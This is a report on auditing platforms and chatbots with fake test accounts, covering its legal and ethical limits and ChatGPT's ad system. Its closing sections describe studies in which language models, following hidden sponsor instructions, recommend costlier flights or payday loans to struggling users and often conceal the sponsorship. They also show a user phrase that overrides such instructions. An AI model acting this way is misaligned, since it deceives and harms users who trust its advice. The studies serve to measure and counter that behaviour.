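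An early study of YouTube used repeated measurements to detect a decline in recommended conspiracy videos, which a single audit at the end could not have shown. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) tracked the site's recommendations after YouTube promised to promote fewer such videos. The researchers reviewed eight million recommendations over 15 months and found that conspiracy videos had become 40 percent less common, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Dr. Hany Farid & UC Berkeley Researchers Release Report On YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm*. YouTube had claimed a 70 percent reduction, but it counted the time people spent watching recommended conspiracy videos, while the researchers counted recommendations, so the two figures do not directly conflict.

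The main cost is labor. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on their repetition. Solarova and colleagues note in *Beyond the Checkbox* that auditors need separate software for each platform and must adjust it for each question. They work at the same institute as Mosnar and colleagues and also favor continuous audits. Accounts can cost less. Chandio and colleagues bought theirs from Google for $8 a month each, so 40 accounts would cost $3,840 a year.

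Continuous audits also need a different design, preferably one that keeps some accounts all year and starts new ones every month. With only the old accounts, any change could come from the platform or from the accounts' growing histories, and new accounts alone would cover only new users. Comparing March's new accounts with April's shows how the platform has changed, and comparing old and new accounts in April shows the effect of history. The auditor must also expect false alarms, because twelve independent monthly tests at the 5 percent level have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one even if nothing changes.

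The longer an audit runs, the more chances a platform has to recognize its accounts, and publishing the personas makes recognition easier. An auditor can delay publication until a set of accounts has been retired, but the next set will probably resemble it. The auditor can also publish half of the personas and keep a matching half secret. Suppose both halves start with 20 harmful pairings per 10,000 slots. If the rate later falls to 2 for the published personas but only to 18 for the secret ones, most of the company's improvement is limited to the published personas. If both rates fall to 2, the improvement probably extends to real users who resemble the personas.

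## Legal and ethical limits on running fake accounts

An auditor who secretly runs test accounts on a platform deceives the company and usually breaks its terms of service. In the United States, researchers used to worry mainly that this was a crime under the anti-hacking law. Courts have since narrowed that law, so platforms now rely more on their contracts with users. Some legal scholars have also begun to ask whether a fake account could count as fraud.

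### The US law against hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's rules violated the Act. If it did, anyone who signed up under a false name on a site that required real names could be committing a federal crime.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the act more narrowly. The case concerned a police officer who had taken money to search a license-plate database. The Court ruled that people entitled to use a computer system do not violate the act by using it for a purpose the owner has forbidden. However, as Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler note in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the Court did not say that only technical barriers count. A platform can therefore still argue that its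 terms limit who has access.

A lower court had already given a similar ruling to researchers who wanted to run fake accounts. They included Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper described the five kinds of audit, and they had sued the government because they feared prosecution under the CFAA. In 2018 the court, a federal court in Washington, recognized that they had a First Amendment interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities" to websites. In 2020 it ruled that the act did not cover their research and dismissed the case, which gave them nearly as much as a win would have. Other courts do not have to follow that decision.

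In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors to decline to prosecute good-faith security research. That policy may not help someone who audits betting advertisements, because such an audit is hard to describe as security research.

Auditors take a greater risk if they get around a technical barrier. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately prohibits bypassing measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Xiao and colleagues see no such problem with sock puppets that use a platform as its designers intended. Kaplan and colleagues copied viewing histories by rewriting the TikTok app's messages and adding the security codes that TikTok checks. They probably came closer to violating this law than a team whose accounts only scroll.

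### Suing for breach of contract

The most closely watched contract case concerns scraping, the automated copying of data from a website. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) opened a Twitter account in 2019 and so accepted terms that banned scraping without permission. For a report in February 2023, it used a scraping tool to collect posts from ten accounts that Elon Musk had reinstated after buying the company. CCDH estimated that these accounts would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. The company, by then renamed X, sued that July, claiming that CCDH's publications had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

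Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024), he gave several reasons why X could not recover this money through a contract claim:

- A company can recover such losses only if they were foreseeable when the two sides made the contract. In 2019 CCDH could not have known that Musk would buy Twitter and restore banned accounts.
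- The losses came from what CCDH published. X conceded that it would have had no damages if CCDH had scraped the site and said nothing.
- Under the First Amendment, a company cannot avoid the strict requirements of defamation law by suing over its damaged reputation under another name.

The point about foreseeability would help a typical sock-puppet auditor much less, because they open the accounts a few days before the audit and may well expect advertisers to react to the results. The other two reasons protect people who use fake accounts as much as people who scrape.

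Neither of them covers costs that a company would have had even if the auditor had published nothing. Breyer discussed a case in which anti-abortion activists infiltrated Planned Parenthood's conferences and secretly recorded its staff. The Ninth Circuit let Planned Parenthood recover what it had spent dealing with the infiltration and improving security. A platform could similarly claim the cost of finding and removing an auditor's accounts. For 40 accounts that cost would presumably be small, although defending the lawsuit could be expensive.

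X appealed. According to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, the Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026, and had not ruled by early December. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that the judges seemed skeptical of X's arguments. One questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

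In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), three civil liberties groups, the ACLU, EFF and Knight Institute, ask the Ninth Circuit to go further and hold that X's ban on scraping is void when X uses it against public-interest research. California courts can refuse to enforce a contract if public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. If the court agreed, researchers would no longer have to depend on the platform's failure to prove damages.

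But a court could accept that argument for scraping public posts, which deceives nobody, and still enforce a ban on fake accounts. The ban also protects users from scams and harassment, so the platform has a stronger interest for the court to weigh against the research.

Platforms can also suspend researchers' accounts without going to court. Facebook did this to Laura Edelson and others at New York University who were studying its political advertising. Xiao and colleagues point out that researchers have little right to be on a platform. A sock-puppet auditor is much more likely to be banned halfway through an audit than to be sued.

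### When an AI agent does the browsing

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity raised the question of who is accessing a website when software does the browsing. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4.

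*Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA or a similar California law.

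Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported in August. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning helps companies that make AI agents but does little for people who run fake accounts. Morosini and colleagues had a language model from OpenAI decide how their accounts reacted to posts on X. Under that reasoning, the researchers, not OpenAI, accessed X. Whether they were allowed to do so still depends on *Van Buren* and on X's terms.

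The ruling may be more useful to a university that writes auditing software for volunteers to run on their own computers, although a platform could still enforce its terms against the volunteers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as limiting their holding to "access" under the CFAA and cites a footnote that preserves Amazon's right to enforce its terms against its own customers. Those customers were using real accounts in their own names, so the judges had no reason to consider invented ones.

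The judges distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company's systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Power Ventures kept accessing the site after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. An auditor who opens new accounts after receiving such a letter would be in a much weaker position than one who has only broken the site's terms.

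### Whether a fake account is fraud

Xiao and colleagues became interested in fraud while planning a study of online age checks. They had taken care to avoid unauthorized access, but they still needed to show the systems false information, and their legal advisers were more worried about that. The broadest federal law on the subject is the wire fraud statute, under which prosecutors must prove four things:

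1. The defendant made a material deception, meaning one that mattered to the victim.
2. The defendant intended to defraud.
3. The defendant used interstate communications, which for some courts includes anything sent over the internet.
4. The scheme would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded.

A sock puppet is plainly deceptive and uses the internet, so a wire fraud case would depend on intent and property. An auditor who makes no money could still be liable, because the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property. A feed that TikTok shows free to anyone who signs up is hardly confidential. TikTok might have a better argument that the workings of its recommender are confidential, if an auditor had inferred them from thousands of such feeds.

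Courts have sometimes protected undercover journalists from fraud claims. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), reporters sent people with hidden cameras into an eye clinic. The appeals court rejected the fraud claim, partly because the only "scheme" was to expose bad practices to the public. This reasoning fits an audit that catches a platform breaking its own promises to parents. It fits a harmful combination less well, since the debt video and the betting advertisement may both be lawful and within the platform's rules. The platform could then argue that the auditor exposed no bad practice.

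It is also unsettled whether deceiving a computer counts as fraud. Prosecutors argued that it does in their case against Aaron Swartz, who had downloaded articles in bulk from the academic library JSTOR and changed his computer's network addresses to avoid detection. Swartz died before trial. In 2024 a California court rejected a related argument by Meta against Bright Data, a commercial scraping company, because internet addresses change all the time. That case concerned state business law, but it offers some reassurance to auditors who use proxy servers to make accounts appear to be in other countries.

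Fake identity documents carry more legal risk than fake accounts. Separate federal laws prohibit making and using them, and a court has let a claim go forward against activists who used a fake ID to enter a conference. If a platform requires a passport or driver's license to verify that an account holder is an adult, an auditor should not forge one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that researchers who must test such checks borrow a method from film prop makers, whose documents look convincing only on camera. Researchers could, for instance, use one-sided cards with obviously fictitious details. This may still carry legal risk, because some courts don't require a fake to be convincing.

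The chance of prosecution is probably small for an ordinary audit, but Xiao and colleagues warn that governments may have their own reasons to discourage research. A state that has just made age checks compulsory might want to avoid evidence that they fail. Team members also face different risks. A tenured professor could survive an investigation that would end a graduate student's visa, so the accounts should not all be in the student's name by default.

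Auditors can reduce the risk by inventing only what the test requires, checking that no persona matches a real person, and paying the normal price for anything they buy. They should also consult a lawyer, because approval from a university's ethics board does not settle the legal questions, though many academics assume it does.

### Access to data in the European Union

European law, unlike US law, gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) provides two routes. Under paragraph 4, in full effect since October 29, 2025, researchers can apply through national regulators for data that is not public. Under paragraph 12, in effect since 2023, platforms must give eligible researchers access to data that is publicly accessible in their online interface. In both cases, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats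 to fundamental rights or public security.

The European Commission, which enforces the act, first showed how it interprets paragraph 12 in its decision against X. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision's findings on X's conduct. X had no defined process for assessing applications in the first five months and approved none. It later had three employees working on them part-time, and in May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7 percent. The data it gave successful applicants was equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

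The Commission also rejected several of X's conditions. Researchers do not need to live in the EU or belong to an institution to use paragraph 12, and X cannot charge them. Most importantly for auditors, the Commission said that a contract term that prohibits independent access, such as scraping, was "in direct contradiction" with the paragraph. Researchers do not need permission in advance, although a platform that blocks them can ask them to show they are eligible.

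X has since committed to free access, faster screening of applications and an end to its contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (July 16, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, and an independent audit will follow. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

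### Whether paragraph 12 covers false identities

Mosnar et al. and Pecher et al., who work at the same Slovak institute, acknowledge that creating bots may break TikTok's terms of service. Both state that paragraph 12 already permits the breach if the research concerns systemic risks.

A reasonable argument supports this. The Commission's decision on X shows that paragraph 12 can override a platform's terms. Researchers can't study personalization properly with their own accounts, because those have years of history. If they can't open new ones, a right to observe the platform may be of little use to them. A ban on test accounts might then obstruct research in the same way as a ban on scraping.

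But the decision was about access to data, and X's commitments concern scraping. Neither establishes a right to use a fake identity. Someone can scrape public posts under their own name, or sometimes without an account, so permission to scrape does not obviously include permission to pose as a 16-year-old girl.

It is also debatable whether a personalized feed is "publicly accessible". The individual posts usually are, because anyone can look them up, but their order and any advertisements shown between them may have been visible to only one account. The order and advertisements are the most important data for an audit of harmful combinations. A court might treat the feed as public because anyone can sign up and receive one, or treat each feed as private to its user.

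The requirement to study risks in the EU could also be a problem. Pecher and colleagues used proxy servers to place their accounts in the United States, and one of their four topics was US politics. The Commission does accept research on other parts of the world if it strengthens a study of risks in the EU. Evidence on how TikTok handles vaccine misinformation might qualify, but a feed of videos about Donald Trump is harder to connect to EU risks. Mosnar and colleagues have an easier case because some of their accounts were located in Germany, France and Romania.

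Even on the most generous reading, paragraph 12 would only limit what the platform can do to the auditor. It would not excuse deceiving other users, using forged documents or breaking US law from a server in Virginia. European auditors therefore have a strong legal argument for scraping and a plausible but untested one for using fake accounts.

Requesting data under paragraph 4 avoids the problem because it requires no deception. A team could ask Meta for records of which advertisements appeared next to debt videos, and how often, for users in different circumstances. The team could then measure how common these combinations are among real users. However, the researchers would have to belong to a research organization, wait for approval, and rely on the company's own records. To check those records, they could run a few test accounts, request Meta's data on them, and compare it with what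 the accounts were actually shown.

### Deceiving people as well as machines

An audit that is legal may still be unethical. Before their TikTok study, Pecher and colleagues held four workshops where researchers, lawyers and ethics specialists identified 36 potential risks. They rated each risk by exposure, likelihood and severity, and looked for ways to reduce it. The most serious included collecting personal data, breaching TikTok's terms, the bots' influence on the platform, and mistakes by the language model that classified the videos.

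To protect personal data, the team avoided collecting details such as creators' names and offered other researchers an anonymized dataset on request. This is sensible because videos about vaccines and politics can reveal their creators' beliefs, but it gives other researchers less to check than raw captures would, and raw captures make an audit easiest to reproduce. To deal with classification errors, the team tested the model on 350 labeled videos and published the results. The model identified the topic correctly in at least 95 percent of cases and the opinion in at least 90 percent.

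Xiao and colleagues consider it less serious to deceive a computer than a person, as long as the deception does not reach people indirectly. An account that only watches videos mainly deceives the recommender. By contrast, they describe an experiment in which 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users who did not know the accounts were fake. They say that an ethics board would ideally review such a study, and that researchers should tell the users afterward.

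Many audits fall in between. The Wall Street Journal's test accounts followed young gymnasts in 2023 and, as far as the article shows, sent no messages, but each follow still added an unknown adult to a real girl's list of followers. An auditor can limit this by following as few people as the test requires, preferring accounts with very large audiences, and unfollowing everyone at the end. Auditors rarely need to comment or message strangers.

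### Side effects on views and advertising

Test accounts can also spread the content they are supposed to investigate. Pecher and colleagues' bots liked and bookmarked every video that matched their assigned opinion, which for some bots was that vaccines are harmful. The team kept the number of bots low to limit the effect. Mosnar and colleagues also concentrated on popular videos and reversed whatever they could after the study, but they could not undo views or the recommendations TikTok had already made because of a like.

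Choosing popular videos works well for a general study of personalization but badly for a search for rare harms. Forty accounts add almost nothing to the view count of a video with two million views, but they raise the count of a self-harm video with 200 views by 20 percent, which may cause the recommender to show it to more people.

Larger audits have larger effects. Haroon and colleagues' sock puppets watched training videos on YouTube ten million times, for a total of about 83,000 hours. YouTube may not have counted all of these views because the puppets were not logged in.

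An auditor using TikTok's website could probably skip liking videos, since TikTok often had no record of the likes that Mosnar and colleagues' accounts made there. An account that only watches videos also leaves fewer traces to clean up.

Platforms often charge advertisers for each impression, including those from fake accounts, so advertisers pay for some of this research without knowing it. The cost depends on the number of ad slots. The table uses an assumed price of $10 per 1,000 impressions, but real prices vary widely.

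| Audit | Advertising slots | Cost to advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Sabri and colleagues' study of TikTok | 24,255 | about $240 |
| Estimating a 1-in-10,000 pairing to within about 20 percent | 1 million | $10,000 |
| Finding a pairing as rare as the one X described in its lawsuit | 330 million | $3.3 million |

A loss of $240 spread over hundreds of companies is trivial, but taking $3.3 million from businesses that have done nothing wrong would be hard to defend, even if none of them lost much. Clicks usually cost advertisers far more than impressions, so an auditor should not click on advertisements unless the test is about clicking. After the audit, the team can give the platform a list of its accounts and the dates they were active, so that the platform can refund the advertisers.

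### Posing as children and finding illegal material

An account that appears to belong to a 13-year-old may attract adults seeking contact with children. Real children may also befriend it without knowing that an adult runs it. Researchers who audit recommendations, as Solarova and colleagues did with accounts registered to 16- and 17-year-olds, don't need to talk to anyone, so they can keep the accounts private and decline all requests. If they want to test whether an adult can message a teenager, they can send the message between two of their own accounts. The profile should never include a photograph of a real child.

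If an adult approaches the account with sexual intent, the researchers should report it and not reply. Continuing the conversation to get better evidence could encourage an offense or interfere with a police investigation.

Auditors who look for sexualized videos of children may come across images of actual abuse. Possessing these is a crime in the United States and many other countries, and a research purpose is generally not a defense. This conflicts with the advice to save everything a platform sends. Before starting, a team needs legal advice and a written procedure for stopping the recording and reporting the material to the police or a child-protection hotline. It may be better to leave the work to a specialist organization such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

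Lawful material can also harm the people who review it. Pecher and colleagues encountered more than 80,000 videos, far too many to label by hand, so they used software for most of the labeling. On the advice of ethics experts, they did the rest themselves instead of giving it to hired workers. Software leaves fewer videos for people to check, but a larger share of them will be harmful, since the videos it flags will include the worst ones. The 17 hours of checking in the earlier labeling example would be hard on one person if every flag concerned self-harm. Several people could share the work in short sessions, with the sound off and the picture blurred whenever the label doesn't depend on them.

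### When to tell the platform

Asking the platform for permission could avoid much of the deception and would remove most of the legal risk. Xiao and colleagues recommend considering this first, but they warn that a company may try to steer the research. Some companies invite outsiders to look for faults, often on condition that they keep the results secret or delay publication. Asking could also ruin the test, because the company would know which accounts were the auditor's and could treat them differently.

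Auditors should usually tell the platform about their findings after collecting the data and before publishing. The company can then check its own records, correct mistakes and fix the problem before publicity leads other people to the harmful content. The Journal gave Meta about three months' notice before publishing its 2023 findings. Auditors should set a deadline for the reply so that a company cannot delay the report by staying silent.

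If a platform is recommending images of child abuse, or a real user appears to be in immediate danger, the auditor should report it at once, even if this exposes the fake accounts and ends the experiment. A self-harm video that breaks the platform's rules is a harder case, because reporting each one would change the feed under study. A reasonable compromise is to save the links and report them all as soon as data collection ends, provided that collection takes days and not months.

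In a continuous audit, the auditor can disclose each account when retiring it, so the company can remove the account's likes and refund advertisers.

### When public benefit justifies deception

People usually defend sock puppets by arguing that they benefit the public and hurt almost no one. Solarova and colleagues describe audits as an independent way to check whether platforms obey the law. It would be strange if a regulator could learn about harms to children only from the company responsible. Fake applicants exposed racial discrimination in housing in a similar way, and those tests had to be secret because a landlord who knew about one in advance could treat applicants fairly that day.

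Xiao and colleagues accept deception in computer security research under three conditions. Researchers must use the least deceptive method that works, the knowledge gained must be valuable enough to warrant deception, and bystanders must suffer little or no harm. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars think researchers should never deceive anyone, partly because deception may damage trust in science.

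The first condition rules out more audits than it may appear to. If a survey or donated data could answer the question, the auditor has no good reason to create fake accounts. A study of how much cooking content TikTok recommends, for example, could probably use volunteers. Fake accounts are easiest to justify when a researcher needs to change one trait and hold everything else constant, or when the people at risk would never volunteer.

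The value of an audit also depends on how likely it is to succeed. An auditor who records 3,000 slots has only a 26 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 pairing, but advertisers still pay for the impressions and the researchers deceive the platform. The sample should be large enough to answer the question but no larger, because each extra slot adds to these side effects.

Auditors are biased judges of their own work's value, because newspapers want striking stories, campaign groups want support for their causes, and academics want to publish. University researchers may have to convince an ethics board, but journalists and campaigners usually have no equivalent. They could ask an outside panel to review the plan, including the rule for when to stop, before they open any accounts.

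Harm to bystanders is a firmer limit. Xiao and colleagues would not accept deception that significantly harmed other users, however important the research question. An auditor may therefore watch what TikTok recommends to an account that appears to belong to a girl with an eating disorder, but should not use that identity to join a private support group, because its members would be deceived into confiding in a fake person.

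## Test accounts and the advertisements beside chatbot answers

A person can tell a chatbot about a gambling debt in one sentence, while a feed would have to infer it from weeks of viewing. In 2026 OpenAI began selling advertising next to chatbot conversations, which gave auditors a new kind of pairing to test: what a user discloses and the ad shown beside it.

In May 2025, Google put ads in the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, as Maier, Sopa and colleagues note in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, two days after Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). The test started in the United States on February 9 for logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By October, the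 program had reached 89 countries and OpenAI had reported annualized revenue of $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

### How ChatGPT matches an ad to a conversation

An ad normally appears below ChatGPT's response, with a label. In October OpenAI also introduced a visual format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image, as it announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). EconoTimes and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describe how OpenAI's software selects an ad:

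1. It turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to look up ads that might fit.
2. A language model interprets the conversation, including earlier turns, and nominates candidates.
3. The candidates compete in an auction.

The help page *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI weighs relevance as well as bids, and considers the user's general location and any hints from the advertiser about suitable contexts. If personalization is on, past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads can also affect which ads the user sees.

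In a feed, a betting ad may appear under a debt video by coincidence. ChatGPT chooses ads mainly based on the conversation, so a lender's ad under a question about debt probably appears because of the question. An auditor learns little by checking whether such pairings occur more often than chance predicts, because they are expected to. It is more useful to test whether the ads change when the user mentions a problem.

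According to the same help page, ChatGPT's replies can also affect which ad appears, at least for users with personalization on. If ChatGPT suggests a consolidation loan, a lender's ad may appear underneath partly because of that suggestion. The user could easily read the answer as an endorsement of the lender, even though the lender had no influence on the answer.

### OpenAI's limits, at launch and now

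OpenAI set three limits on ads in its February 2026 announcement, *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (Romanian for "Testing ads in ChatGPT"). It would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were. It would keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

The second limit has changed most. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default beside medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20.

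| Subject | February 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No ads for users known or predicted to be under 18 | Same rule for accounts, but people who are not logged in may see ads |
| Health | No ads near health or mental health | No ads near a sensitive condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or near significant mental distress |
| Money | Financial advice blocked by default | No ads near "serious financial hardship"; other financial advice eligible |
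| Politics | No ads | No ads |
| Answers | Ads have no influence | Ads have no influence |

OpenAI predicts a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and what they discuss. It has much less of this information about someone who hasn't logged in. OpenAI says that ads in logged-out sessions are suitable for all audiences, but a child could still see them.

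OpenAI's written rules on money and gambling ads are fairly strict. The company bars ads from conversations about gambling and doesn't accept ads for betting, so the bookmaker's offer beside debt advice in the earlier example should not appear in ChatGPT. It also refuses ads for debt settlement and credit repair. But in the United States it may accept ads for credit cards and personal loans from approved advertisers, and its rules don't mention payday loans separately.

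These placement rules go further than the brand safety tools on social media, which protect the advertiser. OpenAI has such tools too, including "Negative Phrases" that some advertisers can set, according to *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*. But its policy also separately lists "sensitive user contexts", which cover grief, housing instability and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI has thus committed in writing to consider the user's circumstances before placing an ad.

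How well OpenAI keeps that promise depends on software recognizing such circumstances. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a language model can identify the sensitive ones among the billions of personal questions people ask each day. Under OpenAI's policy, a passing reference to a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible for ads, and a fictional or educational framing does not automatically make it eligible. Allowing for passing references is sensible, since a ban triggered by any mention of money would block ads on most shopping questions. However, people who briefly mention a serious problem and then ask about something else may still see ads.

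Marketing firms have started counting ads by subject. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported SE Ranking's counts of how often ads appeared across commercial prompts. SE Ranking sells search-marketing software. Such counts can help an auditor decide where to look, but they cannot replace an audit with controlled accounts.

### The first audit of ChatGPT's ads

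On August 5, 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which they describe as the first empirical study of ads in the public interface of a large language model. They created 91 sock-puppet accounts and held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts. The accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Three of the researchers later discussed the results in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

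The accounts represented users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. The researchers based them on the demographics of neighborhoods, so income here means the median household income of an area. (Sabri and colleagues chose another signal for their TikTok audit: they used the price of the phone.)

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, whatever their race. For every additional $1,000 of median income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. That sounds tiny, but it compounds. Over a difference of $50,000, the odds are multiplied by

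0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an account from a $50,000 neighborhood saw ads in 4 percent of its conversations, an account from a $100,000 neighborhood would see them in about 1.5 percent. Because 0.98 is rounded, the second number could be from 1.2 to 1.9 percent.

The researchers found no significant effect of race but cautioned that their sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Income and race varied only between the 91 accounts, so the 127,000 conversations provide less evidence about the effects of either than 127,000 independent observations would. On average, each account had about 1,400 conversations and received about 40 ads.

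It is also unclear why income made a difference. Communicate Online mentions several possible explanations, including advertisers' targeting and differences between the accounts' conversations. Location is another possible explanation, because OpenAI uses it to choose ads, and neighborhoods differ in much more than income. A retailer with stores mainly in poorer areas could produce the pattern without knowing any user's income.

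The audit supports part of what OpenAI says about its ad format. The ads were clearly separate from the response text and usually promoted a company rather than one product. Retail and information companies accounted for about 57 percent of them. But the reported results cover only who received ads and who placed them. They don't compare users who disclosed a debt, an addiction or an illness with users who did not, so we can't tell from them whether ChatGPT produces harmful pairings.

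An auditor can use the overall ad frequency to plan the size of such a test. Ads appeared in about 2.8 percent of conversations, assuming no conversation had more than one. At that rate, there is a less than 5 percent chance that 105 conversations about debt would all have no ads, so an auditor needs at least that many.

### When the advertisement is the answer

OpenAI promises to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers, but other companies may not. A travel site that runs a chatbot might tell it to favor certain airlines, and the customer would see only a recommendation. Researchers studied ads inside answers before ChatGPT carried any ads, for example in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines how ads can also reach an AI agent through the outside tools it uses.

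Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond when a company asks them to favor sponsors. They worded the request as a suggestion and put it in the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from users. In the first experiment, a user asked for help choosing a flight, and the sponsored option cost about twice as much as the only alternative. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, whose wealth the model could infer from details such as occupation.

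Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1 percent of well-off users and 48.6 percent of poorer ones. (For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper gives the rate for poorer users as 27 percent in one place and 0 percent in another. Only 0 fits its overall average of 37 percent.)

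This difference is a form of personalization, and it favored poorer users in most models. But Wu and colleagues also tested users who could afford neither flight. The models still recommended the expensive one 31.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 21.4 percent when the user could afford only the cheap one.

In the second experiment, the user had already chosen a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, but every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. The experiment found no false statements about the flights. However, when models mentioned the sponsored option, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it in about 98 percent of such cases, although it almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably.

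In the most troubling experiment, the user had serious money problems and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models compared recommended the lenders at least 60 percent of the time. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so in 0 to 1 percent of trials, so a sponsorship instruction doesn't make the recommendation inevitable. If the loan is legal, the harm comes from combining the product with this person's circumstances, and there is no separate ad for anyone to review.

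The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so these experiments show what a model may do if a company gives it such instructions. They don't show which companies do so, and they are not evidence about ChatGPT's ads. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested.

A sock-puppet audit could test a real booking assistant, but it would be harder than auditing labeled ads. The recommendations would have no "Sponsored" label, so the auditor would have to know who the sponsors were. The auditor could record recommendations before and after a company announces a partnership, and also track a similar assistant with no such deal.

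OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers is difficult to check. An auditor could ask the same questions from accounts with ads and from accounts that have switched them off, then count how often the answers name current advertisers. A clear difference would be hard for OpenAI to explain. But if commercial influence had entered through the model's training, both groups would get the same biased answers, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

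### The experiments repeated on twelve models

Maier and colleagues repeated these experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and on two of the original models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran 100 trials per model in each experiment. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials and the two OpenAI models in 53 percent, so the basic result does not depend on one set of models.

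The user's wealth again affected recommendations much more than the company's profit did. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points.

The repetition also showed that labeling software can easily distort a result. The researchers used another language model as a judge to label whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight. At first they set a limit too low for one judge to finish its reasoning, so it returned no verdict and they measured a rate of 4.7 percent. With a higher limit, they measured 65 percent using the same judge. Results from two other judges gave rates of 47 and 71 percent for the same replies. Any audit that uses a language model to identify sponsored recommendations has this problem.

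The researchers then added a short request to the user's message to see whether it could counteract the sponsorship. They tried four versions:

| What the user adds | Sponsored rate, ten open models | Sponsored rate, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
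| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the most effective request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, asking for the cheapest flight but no table worked nearly as well. To measure the table's own effect, the researchers would have to ask for a table without saying how to choose a flight.

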